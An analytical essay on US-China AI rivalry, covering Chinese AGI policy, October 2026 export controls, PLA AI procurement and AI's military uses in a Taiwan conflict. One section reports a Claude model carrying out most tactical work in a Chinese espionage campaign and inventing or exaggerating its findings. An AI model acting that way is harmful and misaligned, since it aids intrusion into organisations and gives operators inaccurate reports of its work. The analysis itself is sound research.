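Johnson's case that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI begins with its strongest evidence, which is about institutions. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, had left a professorship in California. In 2023 the city published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", which included shared computing and public datasets. Anhui province held an AGI competition with more than 300 teams, and winners who set up in the province could get subsidies worth millions of dollars. Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025.

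Hannas and colleagues give the most concrete example, which is in Wuhan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' automation institute and Huawei have been building a platform for AGI there since 2021. A second group in the city, linked to Zhu and Peking University, has built what it calls a large-scale social simulator, which models interactions among millions of virtual people. The researchers hope it will help officials govern the city and make the AI more general by letting it learn from human activity. The National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, has included this kind of simulation in its guide for AGI projects.

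The Chinese state does fund AGI research, and people who say it has no interest in the subject are wrong, but the funding and computing power involved seem modest. The ChinaTalk sceptic mentions an industry ministry programme that listed AGI as a focus area and aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips each, about a hundredth of the size of a large American cluster at the time. The ministry grouped AGI with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse, which officials would probably not have done if they thought AGI would decide the balance of power within a few years.

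Johnson's reading of the national documents is less convincing. He argues that Xi's 2018 speech presupposed an ambition to build AGI, even though Xi never used the term, and that the AI+ opinions made "applied AGI" a national benchmark because they promote AI agents. If a speech that never mentions AGI and a target for smart devices both count as evidence, it is hard to see what Chinese officials could write that would count against his reading. But he is right that spreading AI through the economy and pushing the frontier support each other, since deployment brings in money and data, and that a government can want both.

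Qian has a better textual argument, which is that the new Five-Year Plan lists AGI separately from "general-purpose large models", so the ambiguous Chinese term can hardly mean a general-purpose model there. She also notes that the lecture at Xi's study session in April 2025 was given by Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. The idea has reached the top of the Party. But Qian herself calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and the planners promise only to explore AGI.

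The government's treatment of Chinese companies fits that verdict. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and let the public use it. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier in charge of science policy, has said that China won't "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. Any government might say this to foreigners, so it is weak evidence. Baidu's delay is better evidence because it actually held back a Chinese company, though it happened before DeepSeek's success.

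### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of them and require permission to export the other 26.

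The outright bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and AI that writes and mutates malicious software. The proposed restrictions are more telling because, as Chan reports, they could apply to models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. The draft names no models, but Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the size threshold.

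Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export under the rules, but letting foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface doesn't, because the technology stays in China, as the ministry explained in 第一财经's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026). Anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers would also fall outside the controls, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public had until 15 November to comment on the draft.

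New open-weight releases are the hard case for export licensing because publishing a model makes it available everywhere at once. In 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry says companies will get an automatic licence more or less as soon as they apply. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing an account linked to the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October.

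The Chinese state now treats AI models as strategic assets to a considerable extent. The ministry gives safety as its reason for the revision, which it says is routine and aimed at no country. Safety is an easy defense of a ban on exporting automated malware, but a threshold of size or world-leading capability restricts models because they are advanced. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times acknowledged this fairly openly, saying that China used to import technology and now exports it too, so it needs to stop core technology from flowing out. Reuters had already reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

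A month earlier, in June, the US Commerce Department had similarly asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its most powerful models, though it later lifted the restriction. The two governments are acting like rivals by trying to keep their best models from foreigners.

The draft is much weaker evidence that China is trying to build AGI. It also adds 12 solar technologies, including ways of making polysilicon, and few people think China is racing toward a decisive breakthrough in solar panels. Governments control exports of many kinds of technology in which they lead. If Beijing believed that a model like Kimi K3 was a few steps from a system that would determine the course of the century, it would be very strange to grant an automatic licence to give the model away worldwide.

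The companies' aims again differed from the state's. During the summer consultations they reportedly warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. They win customers abroad by releasing open weights. The state news agency reported in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The generous exemptions suggest that officials listened, but the state now has a register of what leaves the country and a rule that it could tighten later.

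### If the two countries are running different races

Most likely, several leading Chinese companies are trying to build AGI with limited means, while the Chinese state wants a strong position in AI generally and treats AGI as one research goal among many. This weakens Schumer's picture of China and America racing to reach the same goal first, but it does little to weaken the claim that they are rivals.

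Brookings notes that Airbnb runs its customer service agent largely on Alibaba's Qwen, that Chinese robotaxi firms are expanding into foreign cities, and that Chinese factories are preparing to make thousands of humanoid robots. In each of these markets, one country's gain can come at the other's expense, as when a company builds on a Chinese model instead of an American one. Beijing supports Chinese companies in these contests with industrial policy. The first premise, that China's leaders intend to lead in AI, holds just as well if they mean to lead in robots and cheap models rather than AGI.

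A single measure can't show who is ahead. The estimate that China is seven or eight months behind is fair for frontier models, but it leaves out robotics, where China has the factories, and adoption, where it may already be ahead. Which lead matters most depends on an unsettled technical question. If AI that writes code and runs experiments can improve itself quickly, the American lead in chips could grow until no other lead mattered. But if machines need long experience of the physical world to become general, China's robots and factories would be the better investment. Qian observes that each country has adopted the theory that favors its existing strengths.

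The evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI is poor, although American politicians often give this as the reason the United States must get there first. But Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are months behind the American labs and are working on many of the same things. If the American labs stopped and the Chinese labs carried on, one of them might build AGI without any official in Beijing having decided to race for it. The government would then have to decide what to do with it, and the October draft gives some idea of how it would begin.

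Beijing could also change its mind. The ChinaTalk essay suggests watching for a sudden concentration of money and chips, along with a change in the leadership's tone. Qian's work implies that these signs would detect only an American-style push, because a Chinese one might at first look like a large order for robots.

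## Military-civil fusion and the Chinese military's use of AI

The second premise of the case for the race frame is that the Chinese state can turn civilian AI into military power. Several Chinese labs are close to the frontier, but their models do nothing for China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), until someone puts them to military use. The PLA publishes records of a surprising number of its purchases, and these support the premise much better than they support the broader view, often held in Washington, that every Chinese AI company is an arm of the military.

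### What fusion is, and how far it has got

*Military-civil fusion* is China's policy of linking civilian firms, universities and research to the needs of its armed forces. Its roots go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to also produce civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi has since made it a pillar of his defence policy, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Technology can flow either way under the policy, but the flow that matters for AI is from civilian to military, which Chinese officials call 民参军, or "spin-on".

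Xi's government set up a Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission in 2017, but *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (Tang, 2026) describes slow progress since then. The army's own newspaper warned in 2019 that the work had stalled in some regions. In 2025 officials were still trying to improve the procedures for certifying suppliers, and many civilian firms still can't get into the defence supply chain.

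American specialists have disagreed about how much to worry about military-civil fusion. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, calls it a consequential part of Beijing's strategy to catch up with and overtake the United States, especially in new fields where the American lead is least secure. A Defense One (2021) article drawn from a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, acknowledged that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. But it criticized the first Trump administration for trying to ban TikTok partly as an "active" participant in fusion, with little evidence of any harm to national security.

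### Intelligentised warfare

The PLA wants civilian AI because it expects to fight what it calls *intelligentised warfare*, meaning war shaped by AI and other emerging technologies. Chinese leaders divide military modernisation into mechanisation (adding machinery), informatisation (adding networks and data) and intelligentisation (智能化, adding AI and other emerging technologies). PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element in modern war. The PLA aims to paralyse an enemy by striking its communications, sensors and command systems, and wants to use AI to help find the weak points.

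Another reason the PLA increasingly turns to commercial companies is that China's state defence conglomerates have historically struggled to develop this kind of technology, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026).

The 15th Five-Year Plan says little about war in its chapters on technology and growth, but its military chapters promise, in EUCLERA's translation, to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities" and to build "an intelligent military system". The plan also calls for common military and civilian standards, major infrastructure that meets defence requirements, a better channel for the military to adopt frontier technology from civilians, and faster national mobilisation in an emergency.

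Tang points out that much of this repeats earlier plans, which suggests that those plans fell short. The promise of "green channels", or fast lanes, for civilian technology is new, and Tang takes it as a hint that obstacles persist. Fusion therefore seems incomplete, since planners would not need to keep easing the military's access to civilian technology if every Chinese AI company already worked for the army. But the policy also seems to be more than talk, because Beijing has pushed it through several plans and backed the latest one with more detailed regulations.

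### From request to delivery

A PLA unit that wants an AI system can publish a request, which may be a notice of intent, a call for quotations or an open tender. The request describes what the system must do and often sets a deadline. Many requests exclude bidders that have operated for less than three years. Firms, universities and institutes then submit bids, and the PLA announces the winner in an award notice that usually gives the price and names up to three bidders. If the PLA has chosen a supplier without competition, it publishes a sole-source notice instead. The contractor often has three to six months to deliver.

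iFlytek Digital shows how short the distance from a civilian product can be. It has close ties to iFlytek, a large company known for speech recognition and translation, and among the 20 military contracts it won in 2023 and 2024 was one for a speech processing and translation system.

Many firms are willing to do this work. A public contract can lead to others that the PLA never advertises, often at better margins than the civilian market offers, and registered military suppliers can get subsidies. However, public records usually end with the award, so they show who promised to build something but not whether it was delivered or worked.

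### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and his co-authors at CSET collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related work that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. To identify these notices, they searched project titles for keywords and had an OpenAI model judge each notice separately, and a human reviewed disagreements. Their definition of AI-related work is broad, covering drones, virtual reality, data processing and smart manufacturing as well as language models.

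At least 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts and 1,560 won one or more. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least two. The shares of value below come from McFaul and colleagues' totals for contracts with a published price.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Share of published contract value | Average contract |
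|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (12%) | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 (72%) | 26% | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 (16%) | 11% | $161,438 |

People can cite the contract figures as evidence that the PLA has opened up to civilian industry or that little has changed. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned firms won the large contracts. Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state firm that makes radars and drones, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities that work closely with the PLA, won 114 between them. iFlytek Digital was the only nontraditional vendor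 to win at least 20.

The "nontraditional vendor" category is also less civilian than it sounds. The researchers put a company in this group if it did not describe itself as owned by, or affiliated with, a state firm or research institution. iFlytek Digital qualified, although until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, which has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. So did Sichuan Tengden, which sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. That sale is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapons system. But Tengden's founder had been deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.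 The 72% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of regular suppliers that are really private.

The universities are better evidence that fusion works. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts. Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their military ties, had listed it as low risk. These contracts were for applied work with clear military uses, so a foreign university vetting a potential Chinese partner could easily miss an important military connection.

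The sums of money are small. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. Purchases are growing, though. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. (The study gives this as a rise of 16%, but its own counts make it 20%.)

McFaul and colleagues also found that each of the three types of supplier won just over 60% of the contracts it was recorded as bidding for. These similar win rates are weak evidence that state firms now face real competition, because the notices list only the strongest three bidders and omit the rest.

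### What the PLA asks for

The award notices show little about what the PLA is trying to build, so in a later study from the same centre, Probasco and her co-authors examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. They concentrated on systems for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most robots, vehicles and satellites for later work.

Many of the requests are for software to help officers make decisions. Some of these systems would read news and social media to predict unrest or political crises abroad. Others would help run battles, including one that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many armies want such tools, but the PLA has a particular reason to want them because its leaders don't trust their officers' judgement.

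Another large group of requests concerns detection. The PLA wanted algorithms that combine data from satellites, drones, sonar and other sensors to identify and track ships, vehicles and objects in orbit. It made numerous requests for ways to detect submarines, an area where the United States has a marked advantage. It also asked for tools to jam satellite signals and to hunt for intruders on its networks. One unit wanted a system that could collect material in at least ten languages and use it to produce deepfakes, and another wanted a way to detect deepfakes. Some requests were more routine, including one for a military security system with over 1,000 cameras and several for predicting waves and fog.

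Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the budgets were small, which they interpret as a sign that the PLA is trying many ideas and expects a good number to fail. Small budgets and short deadlines look like a sensible way to buy a technology that changes every few months. A frightening sentence in a request may therefore describe a cheap experiment that produced nothing useful.

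The study can't establish whether any of the requests produced a working system, or whether the PLA adopted one. It doesn't count the requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. In the space requests, "algorithm" might mean AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, and the study includes these doubtful cases. The requests are no longer online and the study withholds references to individual documents, so outsiders can't easily check the quotations.

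Both datasets also leave out classified work, so the PLA must be buying more AI than the public record shows. The record probably exaggerates newcomers' share of those purchases, because the PLA publishes requests partly to attract companies that haven't worked with it before, and it has usually given major weapons contracts to state firms without open competition.

### DeepSeek models and American chips

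Most of the suppliers in these studies are obscure, but military documents also mention models from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company best known to Americans. A Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the unit wanted it to be capable of "intelligent attack".

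Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly requested tools built on DeepSeek. The platform posts around 25,000 notices every day, so this is a tiny part of what the PLA buys. The number of units that asked for the same model by name within months of its success is still notable.

How the PLA uses the models is less clear. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a newspaper report that they were in use for non-combat work and that combat uses were still being studied. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judges that the PLA probably uses them for intelligence work, but bases this on a defence contractor's claims. The state arms maker Norinco has unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that can drive itself at 50 kilometres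 an hour on combat-support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University say their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify these figures, which look suspiciously neat. Contractors and universities everywhere exaggerate what they have built, and these ones also have reason to please Beijing.

The PLA's researchers also use American chips. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons that cited Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from export to China in September 2022. The same institutions filed 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. The PLA Rocket Force's engineering university filed another patent application citing the A100 as late as June 2025, for a system that detects targets in remote-sensing images. Reuters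 could not establish whether the institutions had bought the chips before the ban. Nvidia replied that small quantities of old, second-hand products enable nothing new, and that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military.

Although Nvidia profits from sales to China, it has a point about quantity, because an army can run a finished model on far fewer chips than a company needs to train one. But DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to train its models, so a PLA unit that runs one on Huawei hardware still benefits from American technology without owning any of it. This is why Probasco and colleagues think looser export controls would help the PLA, and it is a better argument than one that depends on finding a smuggled A100 at a military university.

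### Which companies could say no

A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. The charge may be true, but tenders that name DeepSeek's models show only that the PLA wants them. The models are open-weight, so a contractor can adapt one and sell the result to the PLA without asking DeepSeek.

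If selling AI to an army made a company an arm of the military, several American labs would qualify more clearly than DeepSeek. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to its whole workforce. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform and that xAI agreed to add its Grok models, for work that includes sensitive but unclassified information. That same month the Pentagon warned Congress that military-civil fusion gives the PLA an opportunity to build private-sector breakthroughs into military systems, though the Pentagon was doing much the same thing more openly.

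The important difference is that an American company can refuse in public, explain why, and ask a judge to take its side, although the government can clearly penalise it for refusing. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested, and it went on to prosper. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

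A Chinese company has much less protection. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. The law covers intelligence rather than weapons contracts, and nothing in the procurement records suggests that the PLA forces anyone to bid. Thousands of organisations compete for the work because it pays. A company can probably choose not to take part, and most Chinese AI companies may well be doing so. But if the Party decided it needed a particular lab, for example during a crisis over Taiwan, the lab's managers could not appeal to an independent court or complain to a free press.

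This is enough to support the second premise. The Chinese state can draw on AI companies without running all of them, because it can buy from companies willing to sell and compel the rest when it matters enough. How well the PLA would use what it got is much less certain, given how long Beijing has struggled to make military-civil fusion work.

Even if a lab could refuse to work with the PLA, refusing would do little to keep its open-weight models out of military hands, because the PLA can download them. To keep new models from the PLA, DeepSeek would have to stop publishing them, and the PLA would already have the earlier ones. The PLA can also download the open-weight models that American companies release.

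## How AI could change the military balance

A lead in AI adds to a country's military power only if its armed forces can put the models to use. They could do so in five main ways: finding targets faster, fielding large numbers of unmanned vehicles, attacking computer networks, planning more quickly, and speeding up weapons research and production. Armies have already used AI in war for some of these purposes, but the evidence for others consists almost entirely of forecasts.

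A war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims, is a good test of which side AI would help. China would be attacking, Taiwan defending, and the United States deciding whether to help. *What a Taiwan war would mean* (Dobell, 2026) reports an assessment by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that China plans for a quick win. Anything that helps China win quickly therefore favours Beijing, while anything that prolongs the fighting gives American forces time to arrive.

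### Finding targets

The best evidence comes from the American war with Iran, which began in February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-footage project Google left in 2018. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on a single map, marks likely targets and suggests weapons to use against them. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck without it. By 9 April they had struck more than 13,000, according to military figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

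In an earlier series of exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the American invasion of Iraq. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and only 3% analysing it. This suggests that the speed comes from automating data gathering, which can save a lot of time even if the software is not especially sophisticated.

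The evidence that AI makes targeting more accurate is much weaker. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no such evidence for the early use of Maven. During the Iran war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 175 people. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the strike to apparently faulty historical data and calls this a human error rather than a machine error. That description is probably fair, but a faster system also gives people less time to notice that a record is wrong.

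China would be much harder to target than Iran because it has more ways to jam sensors and shoot back. AI can also help forces hide. In the RAND Corporation study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) expect armies to use AI to manage decoys and deception on a large scale. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains that combining reports from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, one for which no known method is always fast. More computing power therefore can't guarantee that the searching side will win.

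In a war over Taiwan, better detection would help both sides at different points. It would favour Taiwan against an invasion, because the invading fleet would have to cross at least 80 miles of open water, where it can't hide easily, while Taiwan can move its missile launchers among hills and cities. But American ships coming to Taiwan's aid would also have to cross open water, and the PLA has asked suppliers for ways to find them.

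### Cheap drones in large numbers

Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, and a study reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes "a change in quantity that became a change in quality". Most of those drones have had human pilots. Milley, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Schmidt, a former head of Google, describe a 2020 drone strike in Libya as perhaps the first without human input. Armies have shown that cheap drones work and that some can act alone, but the idea that hundreds could coordinate against an enemy that jams their communications is still largely a forecast.

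A RAND paper uses Lanchester's square law, which dates from the First World War, to explain why numbers might matter so much. The law applies when every craft on each side can fire at every craft on the other. It measures a force's strength as the quality of each craft multiplied by the square of the number of craft. If 300 advanced fighters are each nine times as lethal as a cheap drone, their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 cheap drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500. Under this law, the drones would win but lose about 650 craft.

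Under this law, a side can cancel an opponent's ninefold advantage in quality by having three times as many craft. The study estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. Three of them would cost less than two-thirds as much as one J-20 and could match it even if it were nine times as lethal. The calculation fails if most of the drones never get within range or can't find targets.

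Cheap drones suit Taiwan because China's landing ships are expensive and limited in number. But China has the larger industrial base, so it could probably replace its losses faster in a long exchange of drones. Many cheap drones also have short ranges, so American ones would do little good unless they were nearby before the war began. A lead in frontier models would matter less here than factories, since a small drone can't carry the computers that run the largest models.

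### Cyber operations

A lead in models could matter much more in cyber operations, because the model does much of the work itself and doesn't need a vehicle built around it.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its results.

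All of this comes from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for powerful models and vigilant security staff. But admitting that foreign spies had used its product was embarrassing, which makes the basic account easier to believe. The campaign shows that AI can greatly increase the amount of spying a few skilled people can do, but not that it can shut down a country's power grid or keep it shut down during an invasion. It also complicates the case for an American lead, because the model that helped Chinese intelligence was American, and a lead in commercial AI is not much of a national advantage if the rival's spies can get accounts.

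States have long expected more from cyberattacks than the attacks have delivered. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons: attackers struggle to predict the effects, secrecy rules get in their way, and they have too few experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. That could allow many more operations at once, but a general planning an invasion would still have to worry that the attack might fail when needed.

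In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most measuring how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

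Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But, as Quinn reports, the institute's tests could not establish whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

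Seven months is about the size of the entire American lead over China in general capability, so a single model could affect the cyber balance for a time. It is disputed how long that effect would last. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was already as powerful as Mythos in May. Epoch AI found that some comparisons between Mythos and the standard GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos, or tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. On Epoch's own index, GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead of trend. Even on this reading, which is more favourable to Mythos, the model gave its holder a lead of only months, which is valuable mainly to a state that is ready to use it immediately.

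China would have this sort of readiness in a war over Taiwan, because it would choose when to attack and could prepare for that date. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that China already launches millions of cyberattacks against Taiwan each month and would probably rely heavily on them in an invasion. Defenders may fare better later. The RAND paper predicts that AI will write software with fewer flaws, leaving attackers less to exploit, and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts an early advantage for attackers and a later one for defenders. Taiwan would be most exposed before then, especially in the first days of a war that China hoped to win quickly.

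### Planning and weapons research

Language models already help military staffs search and summarise intelligence, and in Maven they can suggest courses of action. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS credits them with a further fivefold increase in targeting speed, but one unnamed source is weak evidence for such a large claim. Defense One (2026) reports that Claude was one part of Maven in the Iran campaign and was not running the campaign itself. Much of the remaining work is routine. The US Defense Logistics Agency, for instance, cites more than 200 uses of AI in its operations.

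In simulations described in a 2025 paper reposted by The Republic of Agora, small staffs with AI produced more workable options than larger traditional staffs, and did so faster. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, describes a tool meant to bring some of that speed to real commands. Options produced quickly are not necessarily good, and even where a person has to approve each one, a tired officer may accept the first on the list.

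Quicker planning would probably help Taiwan and the United States more than China, because Beijing can spend years preparing an invasion, while the defenders would have to revise their plans after losing airfields and ships. But the defenders would need working networks to make those revisions, and the PLA's doctrine is to strike networks first.

Faster weapons research is the most speculative of the five routes and potentially the most important. AI might help engineers design better sensors, missiles or materials, and get them into production sooner. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI could eventually let a state build the means to disable all of its rivals' nuclear forces. No battlefield result supports this, and CSIS could not establish whether AI agents write Maven's code. A state also has to test a new weapon, manufacture it and train people to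 use it. A design that appeared during a short war over Taiwan would come too late, so this route would favour whichever side had more time beforehand and more factories.

### A useful edge and a decisive one

None of the gains demonstrated so far amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. According to the Lowy Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to mean a technological lead sufficient for "complete world domination". Doubling the number of ships an army can destroy, for example, would fall far short of that.

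AI could also give a state an advantage somewhere between a useful edge and complete dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance could defeat its rivals' conventional forces or cripple their infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would remove that fear as well. In a Taiwan crisis, a useful edge might change how many landing ships got through, and subnuclear dominance might settle the battle for the island, but only a strategic monopoly would let Washington or Beijing dictate terms without worrying about nuclear retaliation.

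Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would provide such a monopoly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Jim Mitre of RAND was more cautious, telling senators in 2025 that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim couldn't respond in kind, according to The Washington Times (2025).

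Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle to this. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study AI and national security, told Rodriguez that AI can give a state only limited dominance while its rivals keep a *secure second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. To remove that capability, an attacker would have to disable silos, mobile launchers and submarines at almost the same time, or build a missile defence that stopped nearly every surviving missile. Even a few surviving warheads could destroy several cities. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack, so a leader would have to trust an AI system's prediction about an attack that had never been tried.

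The first reply is that AI might find the submarines and launchers. Shanahan, a retired general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that systems able to locate missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough AI lead could upset the balance that has restrained the great powers since the 1950s. The second reply is that a disarming strike can matter even if it isn't certain to work. If Chinese leaders came to doubt that their submarines would survive, they might give way over Taiwan.

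Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less confident in their second-strike forces to be more likely to integrate AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. A lead in AI would not make a state safer if it provoked the rival to attack, and Arbel and Tokson fear such a first strike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that states have started preventive wars to stop a rival from gaining power. The paper gives reasons to doubt that China or the United States would do so, since both have nuclear weapons, but argues that either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself.

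### Slow armies and fast copying

Even a large lead in AI development may not give a country's military better AI. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Pentagon can take more than a year to approve a model for secret networks. He cites reports that planners used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Iran operations, when the model was about 20 months old. If those reports are right, the American military was further behind the best American models than Chinese labs were.

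Taiwan makes the world's most advanced chips, but its armed forces have barely begun to adopt AI, according to *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense* (Chao and Bresnick, 2026). Chao and Bresnick reviewed nearly 50 articles from Taiwan's military journals and its defence ministry's think tank, and found complaints about fragmented governance, poor data, too little cloud computing and a shortage of trained people. Taiwan also keeps many military systems off outside networks to protect them from Chinese hackers, which makes it hard to run AI that needs fresh data and frequent updates. In May 2026 a special defence budget paid for American arms while cutting domestic programmes for emerging technology.

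Militaries can adopt AI faster once the basic systems are in place. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and had passed 100,000 by September 2026. The PLA also has trouble with procurement, so slow adoption is a reason to doubt both sides' forecasts and gives neither side an obvious advantage.

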